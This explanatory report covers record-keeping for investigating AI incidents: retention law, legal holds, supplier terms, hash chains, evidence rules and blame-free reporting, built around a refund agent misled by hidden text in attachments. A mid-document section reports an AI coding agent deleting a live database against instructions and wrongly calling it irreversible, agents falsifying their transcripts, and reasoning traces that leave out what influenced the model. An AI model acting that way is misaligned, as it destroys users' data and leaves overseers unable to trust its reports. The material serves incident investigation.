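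Both articles cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A hospital that uses triage software on its vendor's servers may control very few of them. The vendor, as the provider, would have to keep the rest. But if the vendor's software calls a model hosted by a third company, that company may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, so the six-month rule may not apply to its records. The rule is about logs and does not obviously cover other artefacts, such as old prompt templates or the policy documents that an agent consulted. An organisation has to decide separately to keep those.

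### Privacy

However, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits organisations to the personal data that their purpose requires, a principle called data minimisation. Its principle of storage limitation bars them from keeping that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. A complete log of customers' conversations about refunds contains addresses, bank details and sometimes an illness that explains a late return.

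The AI Act does not settle the conflict, because its six-month minimum gives way where other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. An organisation with a high-risk system can still start from that minimum, which datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the retailer has no such baseline and must justify a period itself. It can again use its estimate of discovery delay. For example, that its checks can take 90 days to find a fraudulent refund is a much better reason for keeping data than that the data might be useful one day.

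The GDPR also lets people ask an organisation to erase their data, except where the organisation needs it for legal claims. A customer who planted hidden text on day 1 could ask for erasure on day 20. The retailer would not yet suspect anything, so it might struggle to rely on the exception.

Three measures reduce the conflict without removing it. The first is redaction, or blanking out personal details. It is safest to redact only copies and keep the original intact, because software that removes names and account numbers may also remove something an investigator needs, and nobody can predict what that will be. It is sensible to remove card numbers and passwords from the original too, because they rarely explain a failure and do a lot of damage if they leak.

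Pseudonymous identifiers also help. The log holds a code instead of the customer's name or account number, and a separate, better protected table links the two. An investigator can then see that nine suspicious refunds went to the same account without learning whose it was. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing logs with anonymised user and session identifiers for much the same reason. But the customer's name may well appear in the conversation itself, and under the GDPR data remains personal as long as someone can link it back to a person.

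Finally, the organisation can restrict access. Engineers who fix everyday bugs work with redacted copies, and only a few named people can open the full records, if they give a reason. This protects customers from curious staff, but it does less to protect them from a hacker who steals the whole store, a risk that only deleting the data removes completely.

### Legal holds

Courts can penalise an organisation that continues routine deletion once a dispute is likely. A legal hold is an instruction to suspend routine deletion of records that may matter to a dispute or investigation. The usual formula in US federal courts comes from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), which held that a party that anticipates litigation must suspend its routine destruction of documents and put a hold in place.

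It is hard to know when the duty to preserve records starts. According to *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), a review of court decisions in the journal *Judicature*, it starts when litigation is reasonably foreseeable, which depends heavily on the facts. One court required more than "an equivocal statement of discontent", so a customer who types "this is outrageous" into the chat has probably not triggered it. A party that plans to sue has the duty once it decides to go ahead, so the retailer would have to preserve its records no later than when it decides to recover money from the customers who planted the text. In *CTB v. Hog Slat*, failing to carry out a hold required by an organisation's own policy was also enough to trigger the duty, so it is unwise to adopt a hold policy without intending to follow it.

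Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what happens when electronic evidence is lost. It creates no duty to preserve, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains, and relies on the duty that courts had already developed. A court can act under the rule only if three things are true:

1. The party should have preserved the information because litigation was under way or expected.
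2. The information was lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
3. Nobody can restore or replace it through further disclosure of evidence.

If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as barring testimony about the missing material. The court must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before it may presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the whole case against that party. Even gross negligence is not enough for these more severe measures.

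The review's examples suggest that courts are fairly tolerant when records are lost through honest routines. One court refused to find bad faith where a company had destroyed documents under its ordinary retention policy. Another accepted the loss of a computer's browsing history during a routine replacement. But in *GN Netcom v. Plantronics*, where a senior executive had deleted many emails in bad faith, the court imposed a $3 million penalty. Courts applied the rule inconsistently in its early years. About 100 district court opinions had cited or applied it by 2017, and more than 60 decisions had ignored it.

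The retailer would therefore probably face no sanction for the 17 days of logs it deleted before anyone suspected fraud, but it might face one for letting logs expire on day 60, when a lawsuit was in preparation. Even if it avoids a sanction, a retailer that sues a customer over a payment on day 5 still has to prove what happened that day without the deleted logs.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

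A legal hold can expand when the company holding the records cannot, or says it cannot, pick out the relevant ones. The best-known legal dispute over AI logs arose after *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. Other news organisations joined, and in January 2025 the plaintiffs asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve its output logs, particularly those containing their content. OpenAI answered that it had no existing way to preserve only those conversations.

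On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. According to a summary by the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, the order followed the news organisations' allegation that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of its consumer logs since the lawsuit began. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, as well as the ordinary traffic of companies that build on OpenAI's models through its API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model). Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, argued for OpenAI that the order was an overreach and broke the company's promise to delete such data within 30 days. The business product ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt, as were API customers with a zero-data-retention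 agreement, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

OpenAI failed to get the order narrowed. In June, district judge Sidney Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reported the order of 9 October that formally lifted it. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved. It also had to keep any data from accounts that the *Times* had flagged, as Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. Lightcap wrote that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the saved data, and only to meet legal obligations.

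The parties then disputed what OpenAI had to hand over. In January 2026, Stein upheld orders requiring it to produce 20 million de-identified conversations, according to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March, Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more and postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

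In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed a motion for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May order and had to replace more than a million of the 20 million sampled conversations as a result. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

According to the motion, OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The plaintiffs argue that compression made tens of billions of conversations unsearchable, and an OpenAI witness told the court that retrieving and decompressing even a sample would take considerable time and money. Archived records can be nearly unusable, so an organisation should test retrieving records from its archive before it needs them.

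Redaction also went wrong. OpenAI used an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions to the 20 million conversations, roughly a thousand in each. Wang called the result "unusable", according to the News Plaintiffs, and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. OpenAI could redo the work because it still had the originals, which an organisation that redacts its logs as it writes them would not have.

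The dispute also suggests that good indexing protects privacy. If the retailer can select every conversation that involved an attachment or an attempted payment, it can put those on hold and let the rest expire. Otherwise, it may have to hold 40,000 conversations a day, nearly all of them from honest customers.

### What suppliers keep

Under the standard terms, an organisation that has no logs has little reason to expect that its model supplier does. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, unless the customer uses a service with longer retention or has agreed something else, or Anthropic needs the data to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. OpenAI's terms, as archived in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, allow OpenAI to keep most API inputs and outputs for up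 to 30 days.

These periods, worded as "within 30 days" and "up to 30 days", are the longest the supplier may keep a record. They don't guarantee that the record will still exist on day 29 or that the customer can have a copy. On day 47 the retailer's supplier would hold, at best, records from days 18 to 47, the same days the retailer has under its own 30-day policy. The supplier's copy could confirm the retailer's records for those days but could not fill the gap before them.

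Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the supplier usually keeps no second copy. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines the arrangement as not storing customer data after the response is returned, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that flag possible misuse, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Neither would help explain a bad refund. Zero retention protects customers' privacy, but it makes the deployer's own log the only complete record of what the model received and returned. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible in such cases.

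These agreements also became less dependable in 2026. Since 9 June, Anthropic has applied a new retention policy to its most capable "Mythos-class" models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements and even when they use the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives the required period as 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described OpenAI's alternative, a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. But OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to make models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers. It would then keep those customers' content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it.

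A deployer that has told its customers "our AI supplier stores nothing" therefore needs to check that this is still true whenever it changes models. The extra copy is also of doubtful value as evidence, because the supplier keeps it to detect misuse.

Suppliers keep some records for much longer, but people can easily mistake these for the ones an investigator needs. Anthropic keeps its Activity Feed for six years, under a different rule from the content of conversations. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* covers events such as changes to users, access keys and settings, and advises customers to export the logs if they need them to meet their own retention rules. Such a log could show that someone created a new access key on day 1, but it would not contain the text of an attachment.

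### Updated and retired models

Even with perfect logs, a deployer may be unable to replay an incident, because the supplier can change a hosted model without notice, and once it retires a version, nobody outside the supplier can run it. If the supplier withdraws the retailer's model on day 40, the retailer's engineers can try the hidden text on the successor, but they would learn very little about the original from a refusal.

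The deployer can detect some silent changes without the supplier's help by sending the same small set of test requests every day and storing the replies. It should send each request several times because the answers vary. A lasting shift in the replies gives an approximate date for a change, which the engineers can compare with the date of the first failure. Ordinary requests will miss changes that affect only unusual inputs, such as an attachment with hidden text, so the set should include a few known attacks.

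When a supplier is retiring a model, the best precaution is to run any outstanding tests before the closing date. A deployer that runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own machines can archive the files, serving software and settings, which is one of the clearer advantages of such models for investigations.

### Contract terms

Closing the remaining gaps requires the supplier's agreement. The table lists terms that would address each gap and what a deployer can do if the supplier refuses. The time limits are suggestions.

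| Gap | Term to ask for | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days | A minimum retention period, and a searchable copy on request | Log complete inputs and outputs in-house |
| Deletion continues after an incident | A stop to deletion within one working day of written notice, with confirmation | Send the notice anyway, and export what is available |
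| Zero data retention | A list of what the supplier still keeps, and written notice before a model becomes ineligible | Treat the in-house log as the only copy and back it up |
| A court orders the supplier to keep data longer | Prompt notice, unless the law forbids it | Avoid promising customers a fixed deletion date |
| Silent model updates | A fixed version, advance notice of changes to the model or its serving software, and a dated change log | Run daily test requests and store the replies |
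| Retired models | Six months' notice, and supervised access for investigators after retirement | Finish tests before the closing date, or use an open-weight model |
| A cloud company or other intermediary holds some of the records | The same duties for every company in the chain | Keep a list of who holds what, and for how long |
| The contract ends | Time to export all records before deletion | Export regularly during the contract |

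Supervised access is the most ambitious of these. Ezell and colleagues want suppliers to set up secure programmes in which investigators work on the supplier's premises or through a special interface, at least for severe incidents. A retailer that pays a few thousand euros a month for a hosted model is unlikely to obtain this, or much else in the middle column. It should focus on its own logs, which it can keep without anyone's permission.

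A hospital buying triage software has more leverage because it can put its conditions in the tender. The first condition should be that the logs go to a system the hospital controls. If they stay on the vendor's servers, the vendor can delete them after six months, and the hospital may have complied with Article 26 without holding any records of its own.

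## Keeping records trustworthy by forensic standards

The retailer could have edited any log that only it controls. Suppose it sues the customer who received the €164 refund on day 1. The customer's lawyer can suggest that someone at the retailer added the hidden text to the stored attachment afterwards, or that the engineer who exported the logs left out inconvenient conversations. Even an honest retailer may be unable to disprove this. Digital forensics is the practice of finding and handling electronic evidence so that other people, including hostile ones, can check it.

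### What the standards ask for

ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, divides the early handling of digital evidence into four steps. Identification means searching for places that may hold evidence and recording them. The retailer's list would include the agent's logs, the order system, the payment processor, the stored attachments and the model's supplier. Collection means taking away physical items, such as a laptop. Acquisition means copying data, and preservation means protecting the originals and copies from change. In most AI incidents, acquisition replaces collection because a cloud service can't be physically removed.

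Under the standard, outsiders should also be able to follow what the investigators did, and the investigators should be able to justify their methods. Someone who repeats the work should get the same result, with the same tools or different ones. Investigators usually achieve this by copying the data, calculating the copy's hash and analysing only the copy. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one character in the file changes, so two people can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same data.

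A chain of custody is a record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. In the refund case, an engineer might export the agent's logs on day 47, write down the export's hash and put the file in restricted storage. Three days later an investigator copies the file, notes why, and checks whether the hash still matches. If it doesn't, the custody record narrows down when the file changed and who had it then.

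Three companion standards cover the rest of the work. ISO/IEC 27041 covers how to show that a method suits its purpose. For example, the retailer's engineers could put 50 known conversations into a test log and check that their export script returns all 50. ISO/IEC 27042 covers analysis and interpretation. ISO/IEC 27043 describes the whole investigation, starting with forensic readiness, which means arranging in advance for usable evidence to exist when someone discovers an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues want organisations to build forensic readiness into an agent's whole lifecycle instead of attempting it afterwards.

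The US standards agency NIST has a more practical guide, SP 800-86, which Kent, Chevalier and colleagues wrote in 2006 for organisations' own technical staff. It describes four phases: collecting data, extracting the relevant parts, analysing them and reporting the results. The guide treats forensic techniques as useful for investigating ordinary faults as well as crimes, which suits AI incidents, since most will never reach a court. A small organisation that hashes its exports and keeps a custody sheet already has much of the benefit.

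### What disappears first

In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227), Brezinski and Killalea (2002) advise investigators to start with the evidence that disappears fastest. Their "order of volatility" begins with the processor's registers and cache, followed by memory and running processes, then temporary files, disks, logs held on other machines, the physical layout of the system and finally archives. They warn against shutting down a computer before collection is complete, because doing so wipes its memory.

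The table ranks an AI system's evidence in the same way. The lifetimes are rough and vary between systems.

| | Evidence | Typical lifetime | Who can capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's internal state during a request | Seconds | Whoever runs the model |
| 2 | The complete input, and messages between agents | Until the request or session ends | Deployer |
| 3 | Temporary files and browser sessions in the agent's workspace | Until the workspace closes | Deployer |
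| 4 | The agent's memory, order statuses and other data that can be overwritten | Until the next change | Deployer |
| 5 | The supplier's copy of inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days under common terms | Supplier |
| 6 | The exact version of a hosted model | Usually months | Supplier |
| 7 | The deployer's own logs | The retention period | Deployer |
| 8 | Code history, contracts and archived policies | Years | Deployer |

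Investigators use the list in RFC 3227 after they discover an incident, when a hacked server may still be running and someone can copy its memory. But on day 47, the data in the first three rows of the table no longer exists for any refund paid before that day. For an AI system, the order of volatility is therefore mainly a guide to what the software must save automatically as events happen. This applies above all to the complete input in row 2, which Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing so that any change can be detected.

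### Building a hash chain

A hash on a finished export shows that nobody has changed the export since. It does not rule out changes to the log before the export, which in the refund case leaves 46 days unprotected. A hash chain closes most of this gap by linking each record to all the earlier ones as the software writes it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the new record, h_(i-1) is the hash stored with the previous record, || means placing one after the other, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. Anyone with a copy of the log can check it by recalculating every hash from the start and comparing the results with the stored ones.

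Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the refund in euros, divides by 1,009 and keeps the remainder. With a starting value of 500 and a first refund of €164, 31 × 500 + 164 = 15,664, which leaves a remainder of 529. Suppose an employee then changes the first record from €164 to €64 to hide €100.

| Record | Refund | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
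|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €164, changed to €64 | 529 | 429 |
| 2 | €89 | 344 | 271 |
| 3 | €120 | 694 | 449 |

If the employee changes only the amount, the check fails at record 1, where the stored hash is 529 and the recalculated one is 429. If they also replace 529 with 429, the check fails at record 2, because that record's hash depends on record 1's. To pass the check, they would have to replace every hash from record 1 to the end of the log.

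The toy function is far too weak for real use. The employee could change the second refund to €162 as well, and the second hash would be 344 again, leaving the rest of the chain intact. Nobody has published a practical way to find a substitution like this for SHA-256. Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so chaining the retailer's 200,000 model calls a day would add about 6 megabytes to the 10 gigabytes of inputs.

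### What the chain misses

An employee who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate the whole chain, so the altered log, with hashes 429, 271 and 449, is consistent. The retailer can detect the change only if someone outside the employee's reach has kept the original final hash, 694.

If the employee deletes the third and last record, the remaining two still form a valid chain, so the deletion is just as hard to detect. Again, an outside copy of the latest hash and the number of records exposes it. Writing an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, also helps by making gaps in the log visible.

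External timestamps provide the outside copy. The retailer sends its latest hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it. The service receives only the hash, so no customer data leaves the company. If the retailer does this every hour, a dishonest employee has at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed. Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, courts presume that a "qualified" timestamp gives the correct time and that the data it covers has not changed, unless an opponent proves otherwise.

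A Merkle tree makes it easier to prove that one particular record was in the log. The software hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one "root" hash remains. With a simple chain, the retailer would have to give the customer's lawyer every later record up to the next timestamp to let the lawyer check one entry. With a tree of 200,000 records, it has to supply only that entry and about 18 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte and reveal nothing about other customers. The retailer can combine the two methods by building a tree for each hour and chaining the roots.

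Write-once storage prevents changes or deletions until a set date. In the strictest versions, even the account's administrator cannot shorten the period. This protects the contents, whereas a hash only reveals that they have changed. However, a card number stored by mistake also stays until that date.

Deleting records on schedule or at a customer's request would break a chain built directly from their contents. The usual solution is to chain a fingerprint (a hash) of each record instead. The retailer can then delete a conversation and keep its fingerprint, and the rest of the log still passes the check. The retailer should also add a random value to each record before hashing it, and delete that value along with the record. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a short record and test the guess against the fingerprint.

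None of these methods helps if the original entry was false. If a fault in the scaffolding records a €164 refund as €64, the chain preserves the wrong figure. It also cannot reveal an event that no component logged. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows how an organisation reports incidents may design an attack that never shows up in its reports. The best protection is a second record from an independent source. The payment processor's entry for €164 would expose the error if somebody compared the two records.

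### An AI system's account of its own conduct

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run the command without permission and called this a catastrophic error made in a panic. It also said the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin later tried the platform's rollback function and it restored the data.

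The confession was therefore right about the deletion but wrong about the recovery, and its wording gave no sign of which claim was true. The state of the database and its saved versions settled both questions. Panic was also of little use as an explanation, because nobody could check or repair it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. That remedy addressed the agent's access, which can be checked in permission settings and command logs.

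When asked "why did you do that?", a model normally generates a plausible answer from the text in front of it, including the wording of the question, rather than looking up a record of its own computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

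Reasoning traces have the advantage that the model writes them before it acts, but they can leave out what influenced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answers in test questions. When the models used a hint, their traces mentioned it on average only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

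It seems best to treat an AI system's account of its own conduct as possibly mistaken. The retailer can use the account to decide where to look first, but should not put it in an incident report as a finding until other records support it.

Those records have to come from somewhere the agent cannot write to. Three log files produced by the agent's own process count as only one source. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents in an incident at OpenAI had falsified parts of some of their transcripts. An agent can do this without any motive of its own, because an attacker who controls it can tell it to.

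For the retailer, this means the scaffolding should send its logs to storage the agent has no password for, and the payment tool should keep a log on its own side. A hospital's triage software has far fewer ways to interfere with its records, but the same rule applies to any feature that explains a score. If the explanation attributes a low score to a low heart rate, the stored input features will show whether the software received a heart rate at all.

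### What courts ask of machine-generated records

US federal courts ask separately whether a record is authentic, meaning that it is what the party offering it claims, and whether it is reliable, meaning that its contents are likely to be right.

Authenticity is the easier test. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the retailer needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the file is the agent's log from day 1. An engineer could testify about how the system writes its logs. Since 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have allowed a qualified person to certify a machine's records, or a copy of them, in writing instead of appearing in court. Matching hashes are the usual way to show that a copy is accurate. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction by letting a party authenticate a record by showing that the process behind it "produces an accurate result". The essay *On the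 Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a warning, in a 2025 memo for the committee that drafts these rules, that repealing this provision might make it harder to authenticate simple machine records.

A record's reliability depends on what it is supposed to prove. Suppose the patient who waited four hours sues the hospital and offers the log to prove that the nurse saw a score of 0.27. The log is then a record of an event, and the main task is to authenticate it. If the hospital offers the same score to prove that the patient was at low risk, it is in effect using the score as a medical opinion.

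A doctor who gave that opinion in court would have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The rule also covers a doctor who relies on the software. But Judge Furman (2026) points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule does not clearly apply if someone who merely operated the software presents its output. The other side cannot cross-examine the software, and certifying the output under Rule 902(13) proves only that it is authentic.

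The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Its latest version would apply Rule 702's requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if a human witness would need to be an expert to give the same evidence. The party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice.

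Under the draft's explanatory note, the factors judges would consider include what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether anyone has validated it in similar circumstances. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, judges should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable, although an expert could overcome this with validation studies.

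The retailer's logs would mostly fall outside such a rule, because an entry showing that the agent called the payment tool is not an expert opinion. But the rule could matter if the retailer used another AI model to search 1.9 million conversations for hidden instructions and offered the resulting list in court. The retailer would be safer using the model to find candidates and having a person check each of the 212 payments against the records.

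Rule 707 is not in force and may never be, so for now deployers have to work with the existing rules. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public could comment on the first version from August 2025 to February 2026. In May the committee revised the text but decided not to publish it for another round of comments, and in June the Standing Committee, which oversees it, sent the proposal back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the advocacy group LCJ, the committee then scheduled a symposium for October to consider, among other things, whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes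 officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's project on AI rules.

The committee is also working on a draft Rule 901(c) about evidence fabricated with generative AI. A party who claims that an item is fake would first have to produce some evidence of this. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists grounds that the committee's reporter has suggested for such a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. This draft may not become law either. Only fifteen of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in January 2026 had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. But a good lawyer could already challenge evidence on the suggested grounds.

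In Britain's Post Office scandal, courts trusted computer records too readily. Between 1999 and 2015, they convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, in cases that relied on an accounting system called Horizon. English judges presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which the defendants had little means of obtaining. In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that Horizon's faults could create false shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch accounts without the branch knowing. A tamper-evident log would have helped to expose the secret alterations, but it would have preserved the false shortfalls like any other entry.

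### Where the standards fit AI badly

RFC 3227 dates from 2002, and none of the forensic standards was written with hosted AI models in mind. Investigators of ordinary computer crimes often start by making an exact image of a disk, including deleted files. An organisation that uses a hosted model has no disk to image and instead gets an export, which contains only what its query selected and the service returned. The custody record should therefore include the query, the account that ran it, the time, and the number of records returned. Ideally, a second person runs the same query and compares the hashes of the two exports.

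The model is even harder to preserve. The retailer can hash its scaffolding and standing instructions, but not a model whose files it has never held. Its evidence about the model is a name in a log entry and whatever the supplier is willing to confirm. A signed statement from the supplier about which version served the account on day 1 would help, though the supplier may have an interest in the answer. A deployer that has archived an open-weight model can hash the model's files too.

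The reproducibility requirement in ISO/IEC 27037 applies to how investigators handle evidence, and does not require the AI system to behave the same way twice. Two people who extract the day 1 conversation with different tools should get identical text, even if the agent would answer that conversation differently today. An investigator who offers a replay as evidence should report the number of runs and every result.

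Questioning an agent can also change the evidence. RFC 3227 tells investigators to minimise changes to the data they are collecting, but an agent with lasting memory may save notes about the questions it receives, possibly overwriting older ones. Pustozerova and colleagues add that agents may alter their behaviour because of the reporting itself, and that researchers studying attacks against forensic methods have barely considered AI agents. So before anyone asks the agent why it paid, an engineer should copy its memory, record the hash and put the questions to a separate copy of the agent that has no access to live payments.

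## Whether protection from punishment makes people report more

The clerk who spots a strange refund on day 47 may have approved a similar one on day 20. Reporting the later refund could earn the clerk a reprimand, while staying quiet would have no consequences for the clerk that week. Under non-punitive reporting, the organisation promises not to discipline people who report an error or incident, within stated limits. This promise is usually part of a wider policy called just culture, which protects people who make honest mistakes but still sanctions gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

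Promising people protection from punishment probably increases reporting where fear keeps them quiet. Most of the evidence comes from aviation and hospitals, and it is weaker than its reputation suggests, because organisations that introduced protection usually changed several other things at once.

### What a count of reports measures

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = incidents × chance of noticing × disclosure rate

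The disclosure rate is the share of noticed incidents that staff report. Suppose the retailer's agent pays 200 bad refunds in a quarter, and staff notice 20 of them and report four, a disclosure rate of one in five. The retailer then promises not to punish anyone who reports, and receives twelve reports the next quarter. The table shows three ways this increase could happen.

| | Bad refunds | Chance of noticing | Disclosure rate | Reports |
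|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 200 | 10% | 20% | 4 |
| Next quarter, if staff are more open | 200 | 10% | 60% | 12 |
| Next quarter, if the agent fails more often | 600 | 10% | 20% | 12 |
| Next quarter, if a new screen makes bad refunds easier to spot | 200 | 30% | 20% | 12 |

The changes can also cancel each other out. If the disclosure rate triples while failures fall by two thirds, the retailer still receives four reports and may wrongly conclude that its promise had no effect.

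Counts can also be too low because reports are lost after people file them. In 1981 three quarters of US air traffic controllers lost their jobs after going on strike. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, then cited a falling number of reported near collisions as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how a consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never reached its database. The FAA raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its count for 1984 from 299 to 589. Reported near collisions had been rising since the strike. A retailer's count would also be too low if its supervisors threw away reports they thought were trivial.

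A fall in reports is also hard to interpret. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), from a safety foundation for US charter airlines, shows monthly reports from members dropping from 210 in January to 146 in June. It lists seasonal weather, better compliance and training as possible explanations, but also notes that members may have become less willing to report.

An organisation needs a count of incidents that does not depend on reports to learn anything about disclosure. The retailer could audit a random sample of refunds and check what share of the bad ones had been reported. That share is the chance that an employee notices a bad refund multiplied by the disclosure rate. Separating the two is harder, because an employee who kept quiet has a good reason to say that they noticed nothing.

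### NASA's system and the FAA's waiver

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed in Virginia, killing 92 people. The following April the FAA started a programme for reporting safety incidents, but it attracted little support. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) attributes this to distrust. Aviation groups believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study of near collisions, and the FAA could also punish the people it wanted reports from.

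In 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which had no power to discipline pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) removed names from reports, aiming to do so within 72 hours, and sent back the strip of the form that held the reporter's details as proof of filing. If somebody reported an incident within five days, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved. The waiver did not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA could still act against recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct if it had independent evidence.

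The waiver pilots get today has somewhat different conditions. According to Dyer's *Aviation Safety and Reporting System ASRS in Jeopardy*, a pilot must report within ten days, the violation must be inadvertent and not criminal, and the protection works only once every five years. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no penalty.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. A voluntary, non-punitive system can therefore attract reports for decades. But these figures do not show what share of incidents people report, because nobody knows how many went unreported.

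The 1976 agreement also combined the waiver with a neutral recipient and stronger confidentiality, so it is unclear how much the waiver contributed to the system's success. According to Eisenbraun, the FAA, the aviation groups and the system's managers all judged the waiver "an absolutely critical incentive" when the system began, but they were predicting its effect and had not measured it.

The waiver may also affect which incidents people report. A pilot who thinks a controller saw the mistake has a lot to gain from filing a report, but a pilot whose mistake nobody saw gains much less and may prefer to save the waiver for later.

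### Denmark's 2001 law

Denmark is closer to a test, because there are counts from before and after the change. By 2000, Danish controllers were failing to report losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) attributes this to fear of sanctions, especially among controllers who were partly responsible. The chairman of the controllers' association described the problem on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked the association to explain its case.

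The Danish parliament adopted the new law on 3 May 2001 (Folketinget, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart*, 2001). The law made three changes at once. It required pilots, controllers and several other groups to report safety occurrences, and they could be fined if they did not. It made it an offence to disclose a reporter's identity without authority. It also protected people who reported within 72 hours from prosecution and discipline, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

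The best-known figures come from the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year under the new reporting law, compared with 15 the year before. The like-for-like increase was probably less than 65-fold. The same document gives 40 to 50 reports of losses of separation, again compared with 15. If all 15 of the earlier reports were losses of separation, reports of that kind rose about threefold. Many of the other reports probably concerned lesser matters that the law now required controllers to report, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure.

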